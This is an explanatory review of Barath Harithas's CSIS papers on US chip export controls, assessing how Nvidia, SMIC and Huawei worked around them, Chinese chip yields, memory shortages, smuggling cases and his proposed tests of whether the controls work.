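# Barath Harithas on Chinese chip progress under US export controls

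## Harithas's work and the US chip controls of 2022 to 2024

Barath Harithas is a former senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he wrote about US export controls on semiconductors in 2024 and early 2025. He worked in CSIS's Economics Program and its Scholl Chair in International Business. The controls limit sales to China of the chips that train and run AI models, and of the machines, parts and software needed to make them. His papers cover how the controls work, how Chinese buyers get around them, and what would count as evidence that the controls are succeeding.

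None of the papers is a study of SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced processors, or of Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips. His views on the two companies come from passages in papers about something broader. In rough order, the papers are:

- April 9, 2024: *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* follows smuggled chips from first purchase to transshipment. Harithas identifies 11 smuggling tactics and proposes that the US government certify chip distributors.
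- October 29, 2024: *From Reaction to Strategy*, an essay in the CSIS collection *Staying Ahead in the Global Technology Race*, argues that enforcement should concentrate on chipmaking machines, which are much harder to smuggle than chips.
- December 12, 2024: *Where the Chips Fall*, by Harithas and Schumacher (2024), is a history of the rules. Andreas Schumacher had been a visiting technology fellow at CSIS.
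- January 2025: *Securing the AGI Laurel* proposes computing power as the yardstick of US-China competition. The month comes from a CSIS newsletter, *The Economic Security Spotlight*, which announced the paper just before the change of administration.
- February 2025 or later: *The AI Diffusion Framework* examines a US rule that sorted all countries into three tiers of access to AI chips. It mentions a blog post of February 4.
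- Probably soon afterwards: *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, with Fang-Wei Lin, a former lawyer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, explains what companies had to do to comply. It sends readers to an earlier CSIS article for the details of the three tiers.
- Undated: *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, with Joseph Majkut, Cy McGeady and Karl Smith, estimates how many chips AI will need by 2030.

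### Chips, machines and legal tools

An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted for AI work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend chips. Chipmakers label a manufacturing process by its "node", in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means denser circuits, and processors at 16 or 14 nm and below count as advanced under the US rules.

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer lines than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. China can buy some DUV machines but no EUV machines. A factory with only DUV machines can still reach finer nodes by multi-patterning, which splits one fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them on top of each other. This method costs more, but SMIC used it to make a 7 nm phone processor for Huawei.

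An accelerator also needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor, and without it the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Harithas and Schumacher put the gain over ordinary memory at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes per second to 3.35 terabytes. (That sets one ordinary memory module against all the HBM stacks on an Nvidia H100 together. Stack for module, the gain is smaller, though still large.)

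The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people whose activities it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Sending them controlled goods requires a licence, which BIS refuses by default for many of them. The first Trump administration added Huawei to the list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

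The other tool is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which gives BIS authority over goods made abroad if American technology, software or equipment was used to make them. In 2020 BIS used it to stop TSMC from manufacturing chips that Huawei had designed. The chips were made in Taiwan, but TSMC's factories used American machines, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains.

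### October 2022 and the three kinds of gap

The Biden administration moved from blocking particular companies to blocking whole technologies. BIS issued the first of these controls on October 7, 2022, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. Harithas and Schumacher date them to September 2022, probably conflating the controls with a call that month by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI.

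BIS cut off China's access to the most advanced chips, then to the software and machines it could use to design and make its own, and then to the components it could use to build those machines. The chip controls applied only to chips that reached both of two numerical thresholds.

One number was processing performance, which BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Harithas and Schumacher wrongly give the unit as giga-operations per second. The other number was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which had a limit of 600 gigabytes per second.

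Harithas and Schumacher sort what went wrong into three kinds of gap:

- A *technical gap* is a mistake by the rule-writers. BIS measures the wrong thing or leaves something out, so goods that matter for AI stay on sale.
- *Legal circumvention* is a company's response to a rule. It reads the text, then changes its product or moves its production so as to stay just inside the law.
- *Illegal evasion* is breaking the law, by smuggling for instance.

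BIS can close a technical gap or end a legal workaround by rewriting the rule, but the change does little against smugglers unless somebody enforces it.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's response to the 2022 rules is the standard example of legal circumvention. The rules covered chips that reached limits on both processing power and the speed of the link between chips, which was set at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both, so it made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that kept the processing power that matters for AI but had a slower link. Harithas and Schumacher give the new speeds as 400 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 300 for the H800, whereas the Congressional Research Service gives 400 for both. Either figure is below the limit, so Nvidia could keep selling to China.

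A slow link is a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, because they have to keep exchanging results. But engineers can work around it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS itself concluded that the modified chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", a phrase CSIS quotes.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." BIS had taken about a year to control the A800 and H800, which it added to the controlled list in its October 2023 update. In November, Nvidia announced a new set of chips for China, including the H20.

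The case also shows that the three categories overlap. Harithas and Schumacher count the interconnect limit as a technical gap too, because BIS had put too much weight on a number that manufacturers could easily adjust. The same flawed threshold therefore appears in two categories, as the government's error and as Nvidia's use of that error. This is reasonable as long as readers don't count the two entries as separate gaps.

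### The October 2023 update

BIS dropped the interconnect test. According to Harithas and Schumacher, it also lowered the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600 because it recognised that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Their account simplifies the rule. A score of 4,800 still brought a chip under control by itself, but lower scores, down to 1,600, counted only in combination with performance density, which Rapa (2024), in *The Silicon Curtain*, defines as TPP divided by the area of silicon. Without a density test, a company could have split one powerful design into several small chips, each under the limit.

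Harithas and Schumacher describe density as an extra criterion alongside a lower ceiling, so a reader could easily conclude that nothing above 1,600 was legal to sell. The H20 scores roughly 2,370, but Nvidia could offer it in China because that score is low for such a large chip.

The update also extended BIS's equipment controls to Chinese design firms that use American design software, according to the Congressional Research Service. Observers saw this as an attempt to stop those firms from sending advanced designs to factories abroad. After American lobbying, the Netherlands agreed to restrict its most capable DUV machines, starting with the NXT:2000i.

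BIS also applied the chip restrictions to 43 more countries, since a Chinese company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary or partner abroad. Harithas and Schumacher classify such purchases, along with Chinese stockpiling, as illegal evasion. That label fits badly, because buying ahead of a ban is lawful and, as Harithas acknowledged in a later paper with Lin, most non-Chinese companies had needed no licence to buy the chips. Much of what the extension stopped looks more like legal circumvention.

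### The December 2024 update

*Where the Chips Fall* omits a spring 2024 revision that came between the controls of October 2023 and December 2024. The revision was mostly administrative. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) lists changes such as splitting one licence exception in two and revising the status of the masks that EUV machines use. The package of December 2, 2024 was far larger. It controlled HBM for the first time and, by the law firm Morrison Foerster's (2024) count, covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software.

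Memory is the clearest example of a technical gap. The rules of 2022 and 2023 measured how fast a chip computes but took little account of how fast data reaches it, so Chinese firms kept buying high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in bulk. In 2023 SK Hynix had 53 percent of the HBM market, Samsung 38 percent and Micron, the only American company of the three, 9 percent. BIS could restrict sales by the two South Korean firms through the Foreign Direct Product Rule because both use American equipment. CSIS puts the cut-off for the China-wide ban at 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of memory. That threshold allows conditional sales of HBM2, which dates from 2016, but bans HBM2E, which Huawei's accelerators depended on, and everything newer.

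Harithas and Schumacher suggest that controlling HBM could be more effective than controlling GPUs alone, because so few companies supply it. The argument is plausible, but the HBM ban came after years of unrestricted sales and could not affect memory already stored in China.

The December rules also addressed a second legal workaround. An American equipment maker could not ship certain machines to an advanced Chinese factory from the United States, but it could ship the same machines from a plant in another country, provided no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing them. BIS responded with a version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule written for chipmaking equipment. Under this rule, the controls may apply to a machine if it contains even one chip made with American equipment. In 2024 practically every chipmaking machine in the world met that condition, including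 Chinese ones. Harithas and Schumacher misstate the test when they describe the rule as covering equipment from any facility that contains a single US chip.

The paper's example of illegal evasion is the smuggling of advanced chips and whole servers, in orders that sometimes exceeded $100 million. BIS responded with eight new "red flags", warning signs that oblige an exporter to investigate before it ships. Red Flag 27 came from a case unrelated to smuggling. A bridge joined SMIC's advanced factory to an older-generation one, and an automated overhead track carried wafers between them. A supplier could sell to the older factory with compliant paperwork even though the two worked as a single plant. Exporters must now check for such physical links.

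Harithas and Schumacher add that BIS imposed a "knowledge standard", which they describe as a tougher requirement for companies to show that their goods are not diverted. The Congressional Research Service describes the standard as a limit on a company's liability for the end use of its exports. Both descriptions can be true, but the second better explains why red flags have not resolved the problem of diversion.

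BIS also added 140 entities to the Entity List, including several chip companies that had appeared independent but were linked to Huawei. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service noted that ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make its own HBM, was still not on the list and could buy American equipment.

### Why Harithas wants allied controls

*Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the success of the controls depends on "multilateralization", or allied governments adopting the same restrictions. Some chipmaking machines come from foreign companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and if these companies can sell what American ones may not, China will buy from them instead. Harithas had made the same argument in *From Reaction to Strategy*, writing that American controls should be the castle's portcullis and not its keep. The view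 was common at CSIS. *Balancing the Ledger*, another of its papers, also ties success to harmonising the rules with allies.

Under the December rules, a single chip can bring a foreign machine under American law, which arguably lets Washington forbid its sale without Dutch or Japanese consent. But BIS used that power as a bargaining tool. It exempted companies exporting from countries with equivalent controls from the new rule, and exempted 33 countries from some equipment restrictions. The power may also be temporary, because it depends on American equipment being used almost everywhere in the supply chain. Harithas and Lin argue in their compliance paper that if the US loses its technological lead, its legal reach will shrink too.

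*Where the Chips Fall* is unreliable on which countries got exemptions. It says Washington had offered them to Germany, South Korea and Singapore, but according to CSIS, South Korea and Singapore are not among the 33 exempt countries. CSIS's government sources described the exemption as an incentive for South Korea to join the arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea matters because its toolmakers could replace some of the American deposition machines (which lay down thin films of material on a wafer) that China can no longer buy.

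Harithas and Schumacher expected agreement to be difficult. South Korea's president had just declared martial law, and the governing coalitions in Japan and Germany were fragile. Beijing had begun to retaliate, including by restricting critical minerals. They also thought that aggressive tariffs or heavy-handed bargaining by Washington could alienate the governments whose help the controls required.

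## What SMIC and Huawei can produce

Huawei introduced its Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023 with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. The phone proved that SMIC could make a 7 nm chip, but not that it could make many of them at a good yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). It also had no bearing on whether Huawei's AI accelerators could match Nvidia's. Harithas accepts that SMIC can make 7 nm chips, but he thinks China's accelerators are too slow and too few.

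### How DUV machines print a 7 nm chip

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, which carries the pattern, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. After developing, the coating shields some areas while another machine etches the rest away. The closest spacing of lines that one exposure can print, called the pitch, is:

pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k covers everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nm and put water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. This "immersion" method gives a pitch of about 71 nm at the theoretical limit. The finest lines on a 7 nm chip are roughly 40 nm apart. ("7 nm" is the name of a generation and does not measure any part of the chip.)

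So engineers print the lines in turns:

1. They print every second line and etch it into a temporary layer.
2. They coat the wafer again and print the missing lines in the gaps, using a second mask.
3. They etch the combined pattern into the chip itself.

Another version of multi-patterning uses one exposure. A machine coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film, then removes the line, leaving two thin walls in its place. Doing this twice gives four walls. Harithas and Schumacher point out that TSMC made its own early 7 nm chips with multi-patterning, so the method was already known.

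Each extra exposure takes more time on the lithography machine, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. The second pattern has to land within a few nanometres of the first, and each added step is another chance for a misalignment or a speck of dust to ruin the chip. The method also needs a lot of other equipment. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), Gregory Allen, who directs an AI research centre there, wrote that SMIC had enough immersion DUV machines for 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below, but was making only about 20,000 at 7 nm. It lacked the American machines needed for etching, deposition and inspection.

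### What the rule-writers missed

Harithas and Schumacher saw the phone as the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated China's ability to work around technical thresholds. But Allen dates the start of SMIC's 7 nm production to July 2021, fifteen months before the October 2022 controls, while Harithas dates it to 2022. If Allen is right, SMIC already had the process and the machines before the 2022 rules, so it didn't find a way around them. The phone would then be better evidence that equipment controls work slowly, because they don't remove machines already installed.

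The equipment thresholds support Harithas's point better than the phone does. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis note in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ASML could still ship its NXT:1980 DUV machines to China, and even to some SMIC sites. Those machines can make 7 nm chips, and probably finer ones if the owner can ignore speed and yield. Unlike a commercial factory, one with state subsidies can ignore them.

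Harithas's other example is the wafer bridge between SMIC's advanced factory, which was on the Entity List, and the older factory next door, which was not. Suppliers could sell machines that work for both old and new chips to the older factory, and SMIC could send wafers from the restricted line across the bridge to be processed on those machines and returned. Controls based on what each factory makes don't work when two factories share a production line.

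*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described the bridge six weeks before Harithas and Schumacher did. The wording is so similar that Harithas and Schumacher's account probably isn't independent confirmation. Both teams infer that SMIC shared machines across the bridge, but neither documents it.

According to Allen's sources, SMIC also obtained restricted machines from other Chinese companies. Two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had legally bought American equipment after telling suppliers they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm. They had too few customers to use it all, so in late 2024 they agreed to sell the surplus to SMIC. By early 2025 the machines were at SMIC's 7 nm factory, along with others from a Huawei plant in Dongguan. BIS added SiEn and Pensun to the Entity List in December 2024, too late to affect machines already in China. Patel, Eliahou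 Ontiveros and Kundojjala had argued that regulators should treat all Chinese chip factories as interchangeable, and the transfer supports their argument.

### Yield and volume at SMIC

The Ascend 910B, Huawei's main accelerator in 2024, has a processor die (a single piece of silicon) of about 666 square millimetres. Roughly 80 dies fit on a wafer, and Allen's sources said about 16 worked fully, a yield of 20 percent. The *Financial Times* had reported 40 percent in February 2025. Allen's industry sources rejected that figure, and he suggests it may include chips that work at reduced performance. He gives a yield of 50 to 70 percent for the much smaller processors in Huawei's phones.

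Die size explains most of the difference. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip plans, the research group Epoch AI uses this relationship to estimate that if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The same calculation gives about 18 percent for the 910B, close to Allen's 20. This match depends on using 70 percent, the top of Allen's range for phone chips. With a phone chip yield of 50 percent, the 910B's yield would be below 4 percent. For comparison, about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's large chips were free of defects when it moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020.

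SMIC can produce large volumes despite a low yield by using more wafers, provided somebody pays for them. It was aiming for 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. Allen calculates that if SMIC used them all for Ascend chips, it would get 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 of the newer Ascend 910C, which joins two 910B dies in one package. About a quarter of the 910Cs would then fail in packaging. He doesn't expect SMIC to use all the wafers this way, because Huawei also needs chips for phones and telecoms equipment.

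### Harithas's quality gap

In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas puts Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia. He lists Huawei's 910B chip at 280 to 400 teraFLOPS (trillions of calculations per second) and Nvidia's best Blackwell chip at 2,250, which is 5.6 to 8 times as many.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is harsh on Huawei. Harithas calls the 910B Huawei's most advanced AI chip, although he counts the 910C in Huawei's output on the same page. The 910C has two dies, so it should have about twice the 910B's performance on paper, which would cut the gap to between 2.8 and 4 times. It is also the fairer match for Blackwell, which has two dies as well. Allen reports that the 910C has about 60 percent of the performance of an H100, Nvidia's previous generation, when running finished models. It does worse at training them.

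Harithas also cites an Epoch AI database in which two of the 263 AI models with known hardware used Ascend chips, while 31 Chinese organisations relied on Nvidia. These figures are weak evidence about the quality of Huawei's chips. Developers outside China had little reason to consider Ascend, so the useful figure would be its share of Chinese models. The count also covers past models, so it reflects what was on sale when developers built them more than how good Huawei's chips are now.

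Even so, Huawei's 2026 chips suggest that Harithas was right about the size of the gap. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit calculations a second, 6.75 times as many as the Ascend 950's 2,000 trillion. In 8-bit work, the 950 has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Yield is probably part of the reason. Huawei shrank the two dies from about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. Assuming the same defect rate as before, the smaller dies would raise the yield from about 18 percent to 35 percent, but they leave less silicon for computing.

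Harithas thought that in the medium to long term Chinese chips might match Nvidia's or be only slightly behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Comparing single chips understates Huawei's capabilities, because it links 384 of them in its CloudMatrix system, while Nvidia links 72 in a rack. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, but it hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how well such a large system performs, and its software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

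### How many Ascends, and who made them

Harithas takes his production estimates from SemiAnalysis projections. *The AI Diffusion Framework* says China would produce 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives a figure of 1.9 million for 2024 and 2025 combined. He treats the number as small, and argues that China would need the chips at home and could not offer the world an alternative to Nvidia.

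In September 2025, Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The total, 1.3 million, was about 30 percent below the projection.

Harithas's bigger mistake was listing the Ascends under domestic production in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, when TSMC in Taiwan had made much of the silicon. Huawei ordered it through shell companies, in breach of US export controls. Government officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies for these orders. SemiAnalysis later raised the figure to 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

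Those dies could have covered nearly everything Huawei shipped. Its 2025 shipments were 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. If every 2024 chip is counted as a single-die 910B, which slightly undercounts the dies, Huawei needed about 2 million dies over the two years, or 2.6 million allowing for the loss of a quarter in packaging. SMIC did make some of the dies in those chips, and Huawei still had TSMC dies left in September 2025, but the shipments are poor evidence of what Chinese factories could produce.

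Harithas can hardly be blamed for this, since SemiAnalysis itself still described the TSMC supply as relatively small next to SMIC's output in October 2024. The correction strengthens his case that China could not quickly replace foreign chips, because many of the supposedly domestic chips were foreign.

### Memory as the bottleneck

Harithas and Schumacher noted in December 2024 that the HBM2E in Huawei's best AI processors came from Samsung, and that Chinese companies had not yet mastered making it. They expected the new HBM controls to keep China at least two generations behind. This is probably the best technical judgment in Harithas's work on Huawei. Oddly, he does not use it in the two papers that followed, whose counts of Ascend processors don't take into account whether there would be enough memory for them.

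Nine months later, Patel and colleagues argued that memory, and no longer SMIC, was what held Huawei back. Their case runs as follows:

- China had obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline.
- The stock would run out around the end of 2025. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main memory maker, could supply only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.
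- SMIC would have processor dies to spare. With unlimited memory, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.
- In trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls. It did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

The first point shows how much delay weakened the controls. Washington's plan leaked in August 2024, four months before it took effect, and Huawei's suppliers took advantage of the time. The last point is useful evidence because Chinese negotiators presumably know what their industry lacks.

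Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. That looks wrong. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, nearly double the 2025 figure, because Huawei designed a chip that does without HBM:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
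| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are speculative, as Epoch AI says, but the table still supports most of the original argument. The number of Ascends with HBM falls slightly, to 750,000, and Chinese memory is enough for about as many as Patel and colleagues had forecast. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei aims it at the stage of running a model that needs the least bandwidth, when the model processes the user's input. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power), compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

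Harithas and Schumacher's estimate that Chinese HBM is two generations behind has also held up. CXMT has moved past HBM2E, but the leading companies have advanced as well, and Epoch AI still puts the gap at two generations.

SMIC's capacity still matters. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call it a more immediate constraint than chip design. They consider the whole Chinese industry, where Huawei's rivals also need wafers. If Chinese companies design more chips around ordinary memory, the shortage will shift further from HBM back to SMIC's capacity.

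### Designing out American parts

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Harithas warns against assuming that China will stand still. He describes Huawei's Tashan plan to replace American components throughout the chip supply chain, including chip-design software. He expects the software to be especially hard to replace because it has to be built almost from scratch, whereas Huawei could build its own phone operating system on open-source code when it lost access to Google's Android.

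China's progress in chipmaking machines has been uneven. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition. KLA mainly sells inspection equipment, so it is easy to outsell in those areas. In lithography, China makes about five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes a move towards limited commercial use.

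*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Huawei funds Chinese lithography suppliers and is pushing SMIC to use their tools, but that the main model has lenses from Zeiss, a German company that sells them only to ASML. Removing American parts therefore does not make the machines independent of foreign suppliers.

### The EUV prototype and SMIC's 5 nm

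EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so one exposure can replace several DUV ones. Harithas reported that Huawei was pursuing two ways to produce EUV light. The main one fires lasers at tin droplets, as ASML does. The other, steady-state microbunching, would draw continuous light from a beam of electrons. Huawei was reportedly testing a prototype of the first kind, and aimed for 5 nm production by 2026 and volume manufacturing by 2027.

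Those dates were Huawei's reported targets, and Harithas hedged them with "allegedly" and "reportedly". They now look far too early. In August 2026 James wrote that China's EUV prototype had not yet produced a chip, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely before 2030. A Chinese start-up has shown an EUV light source with 90 percent domestic parts, but Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts its output at 15 watts. ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more.

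Harithas also expected China to hide its breakthroughs until they were ready, perhaps for a year or two, so a lack of news about EUV proves less than usual. Chips on sale are harder to hide, and Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses SMIC's newest process, N+3, which still relies on DUV. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports that SemiAnalysis took one apart and found lines only 32.5 nm apart in places. Even in theory, two DUV exposures can't produce lines closer than about 36 nm, so SMIC must be splitting the pattern further.

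The title's comparison with 18A, Intel's most advanced process, overstates SMIC's progress. N+3 fits 38 percent fewer transistors into the same area, and analysts still class it as a 7 nm process. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also finds it well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. Epoch AI puts the density of N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be about 20 percent denser and will probably reach Ascend chips in 2028. Allen had predicted that without EUV, SMIC would stay at 7 nm or "perhaps a flawed 5 nm" for many years, and so far it has.

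### Other technical paths

Harithas thought China was as likely to find an alternative to EUV as to copy it. He recalled that IBM and Bell Labs invested in X-ray lithography in the 1980s because they wrongly thought ordinary light was near its limit. He also cited China's success in electric cars, which it achieved without first mastering the petrol engine. The alternatives he suggested include chips modelled on the brain and chips that replace silicon with graphene or other materials a few atoms thick.

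These have produced little so far. One Chinese start-up plans to use such materials to make 5 nm chips without EUV by 2029, according to CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026).

Huawei has chosen a workaround that Harithas does not list. The technique, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, splits a processor into layers and bonds them on top of each other, so that more transistors fit in the same area without finer printing. For its first phone chip made this way, due in 2026, Huawei reports 54 percent higher density and 41 percent lower power use. By 2031, it aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by stacking two or more layers of 5 nm-class circuits.

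Harithas correctly predicted that Huawei would turn to areas that US controls barely touch. China can still import most of the machines for bonding chip layers together. Besi, a leading maker of them, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

Folding makes SMIC's yield problem worse, though, because a two-layer chip works only if both layers do. At a 70 percent yield per layer, about half of the stacked phone chips would work. For dies of 800 square millimetres, Epoch AI estimates that about 1 percent would work, before counting any bonding failures. Huawei plans to practise on phone chips first, and the first folded Ascend is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked processors on a much denser TSMC process in 2028.

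## How Harithas judges whether the controls work

Harithas proposed two tests of the controls in papers published about three months apart. The first, in *From Reaction to Strategy*, is whether the controls hold back indigenization, China's effort to make chips, chipmaking machines and design software without foreign suppliers. The second, in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, is whether China can gather enough compute (the computing power available to train and run AI models) for at least one of its laboratories to match the best American ones.

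The compute test and the indigenization test can conflict. If Nvidia sells 100,000 H20s to a Chinese company, China gains compute, which counts against the controls on the compute test. But Huawei loses a customer, so the sale may help on the indigenization test. Harithas doesn't discuss this conflict in either paper.

### The indigenization test

Harithas starts with how easily different goods get past the controls. In 2023 Nvidia shipped more than a million leading-edge chips at about $40,000 each. One freight box fits 609 of them and would be worth $24 million. ASML sold 53 EUV machines that year. Harithas prices a machine at $350 million. Moving one takes 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates, and the buyer then needs a lot of support to keep it running.

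Harithas concludes that in the short run, chip controls are "at best a tool to increase acquisition costs." BIS has few staff, so he thinks it should concentrate on the machines, spare parts, repairs and design software that China needs to make chips at scale.

This works well for EUV machines and less well for the rest of the list. Software takes up no space, so by Harithas's reasoning it should be easier to smuggle than a chip. SMIC also got restricted equipment by buying it from Chinese companies that had imported it legally, which watching the ports would not have stopped.

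He also gives no measure of indigenization, so it's unclear what result would count as failure. One possible measure is how much computing power Huawei could supply using only Chinese-made memory. Epoch AI thinks this could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028, which would be a good result for the controls. But you couldn't tell from this how much of the shortfall the controls caused, because China was well behind in memory before they existed.

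### The smuggling report

In April 2024, Harithas argued in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline* that chips leak past the controls. He divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, getting them past customs, moving them out of port, and passing them through other countries. He lists 11 tactics, including hiding the real buyer, disguising the cargo and bribing officials. He rates how likely each is to escape detection, and only carrying chips on the body gets a "low". Seven of the 11 depend on human weakness or poor customs equipment, so he expects them mostly in developing countries.

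The ratings are his own judgments, and he calls his findings "mostly qualitative". His case studies include two cocaine seizures, a shipment of electronics to Russia and a man with 239 computer processors strapped to his body. He does not say that any of these involved AI accelerators. Even so, his main conclusion, that smuggling was probably more common than people thought, has held up well.

One of Harithas's arguments doesn't work as stated. He says the chance of evasion rises almost exponentially as smugglers combine tactics and add countries. That is plausible for layers of disguise at a single checkpoint, where an inspector has to see through all of them. But extra borders lower the chance of evasion. A smuggler with a 90 percent chance of getting through each of seven borders has only a 48 percent chance of getting through all seven. Extra countries do make a shipment harder to trace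 afterwards, which is still a good reason for his main recommendation to act before the chips leave port.

There are also few sellers to watch at that point. In Japan, Nvidia's largest market in the Asia-Pacific by sales presence, it had 18 authorised distributors, manufacturers and resellers. Harithas therefore wants BIS to approve trustworthy companies in advance instead of blacklisting bad ones after the fact:

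- Distributors, resellers and shipping companies would need a certificate, which they would earn through a workshop and a test. Sellers that neglected to check their customers could lose it.
- A buyer would have to name an approved shipper at the point of sale, or the sale would be cancelled.
- Each shipment would carry a digital waybill with a unique code. Every month, shippers would tell BIS about any consignment that had not arrived within two to four weeks, and BIS could then inspect the seller.

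Harithas admits that smugglers would forge waybills and that some shell companies would pass the checks. He wants to make smuggling more expensive and honest mistakes rarer. He intends the certificates especially for small resellers that break the rules through ignorance.

The biggest cases since then have not involved small resellers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists public allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and two companies account for nearly nine-tenths of them. (Large schemes are easier to notice, so the true share is probably lower.)

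Certifying a seller does little to prevent diversion if its own staff take part. In one case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly trace $510 million worth of servers to China in April and May 2025.

The other company is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud provider. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If the chips left after delivery, as the allegations suggest, a waybill would still have recorded a successful shipment.

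A registry that followed each chip through its life might have caught this. Harithas chose waybills instead, because nobody had worked out how a registry would operate and because it raised privacy concerns. He recalls that Intel put a serial number in its Pentium III processor in 1999 and backed down after a public backlash. The Megaspeed case makes his choice of waybills look too cautious. One of the bills now before the Senate would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips.

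### The compute test

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Harithas complains that analysts measure what is easy to count and swing between declaring the controls a triumph and a failure. His own argument runs as follows:

1. The controls are a means of slowing China's AI, and advanced AI depends on compute.
2. One laboratory trains a frontier model on one large cluster. China therefore needs enough chips in one laboratory's hands, and doesn't need to match the American total.
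3. The largest US training runs used about 100,000 GPUs, at xAI's site in Memphis. American laboratories were heading for clusters of 300,000 to 500,000, and later a million.
4. China would have about 4.6 million accelerators by the end of 2025, and Beijing could concentrate them.
5. So at least one Chinese laboratory could keep up in the near term, even with a third as many chips nationally.
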